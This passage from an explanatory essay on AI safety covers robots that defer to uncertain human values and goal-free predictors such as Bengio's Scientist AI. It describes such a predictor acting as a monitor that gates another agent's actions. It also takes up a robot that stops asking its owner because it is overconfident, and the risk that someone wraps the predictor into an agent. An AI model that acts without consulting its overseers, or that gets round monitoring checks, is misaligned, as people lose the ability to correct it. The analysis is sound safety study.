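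The robot has less reason to ask as its confidence grows. If it is 99% sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9.8 units, and asking is better only if the owner is wrong less than 1% of the time. Acting without asking is sensible if the robot's confidence is justified, but that confidence may be misplaced. The robot can't infer what people want from their behaviour without further assumptions, and a bad assumption can make it increasingly confident in the wrong answer. If its prior rules out the owner's actual values, no amount of evidence can correct it.

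Uncertainty about human values also fails to protect anyone whose values the system doesn't consult. The fish-farm system could defer perfectly to its owner and still let the fish suffocate if he wanted that.

### Predictors without goals

The other main remedy is to build a powerful predictor that has no goals. Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, Scientist AI, in 2025. They argue that loss of control to an AI requires intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals and very limited ways to act. It would generate theories that explain the data, weight them by their fit and simplicity, and use them to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

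LawZero, a nonprofit, published a more formal version in 2026, with Bengio as lead author. A program first rewrites the training data so that a sentence from a web page becomes a record that somebody made that claim. The predictor must then estimate whether the claim is true, instead of learning to repeat it. This is meant to keep it from imitating people, including their goals and deceptions. The predictor is trained on a fixed set of data and is never rewarded for the effects of its predictions.

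The predictor could also check other systems' actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms, and a separate program allows the installation only if the estimates meet safety thresholds that people have set.

Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. They group the possible predictors by training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. The probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, that probability would be at most one in a million.

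They expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which random variation will rarely produce. They expect C to be small because training never rewards harmful effects. Both arguments are plausible, but the safety of a real system would depend on the actual values of R and C, which these arguments do not measure.

The design removes the forecaster's incentive to ruin the bank, but someone must still choose between the two self-consistent forecasts. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to a separate program that follows written, auditable rules. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests that when a system gives a range of probabilities for some harm, safety checks should use the highest. This is cautious, but people still have to decide what counts as harm and how much of it to accept.

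People could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent with a certain goal would do and then carrying out the answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose using the predictor to check such requests too. Some critics worry more about a practical problem: Scientist AI may arrive too late, because the leading systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match.

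Even a predictor with no goals can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues call a prediction "honest" if it depends only on the data, the prior and the type of model, and not on its own consequences. They state that an honest predictor can still be mistaken because of a bad prior or too little data, and that it is not guaranteed to reach moral truth. They also state that their proof does not cover harm from uncoordinated honest mistakes. Their 2025 paper leaves open which language to use for measuring the simplicity of theories, and that choice affects the prior.

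Suppose the operators of a fish farm use such a predictor to block any plan with more than a 5% chance of causing severe suffering. If its prior and data imply a 1% chance that fish feel pain, it will approve a plan to suffocate every fish on the farm, without any malice or deception. More computing power would not help, because it would only bring the predictor's answer closer to that 1%.
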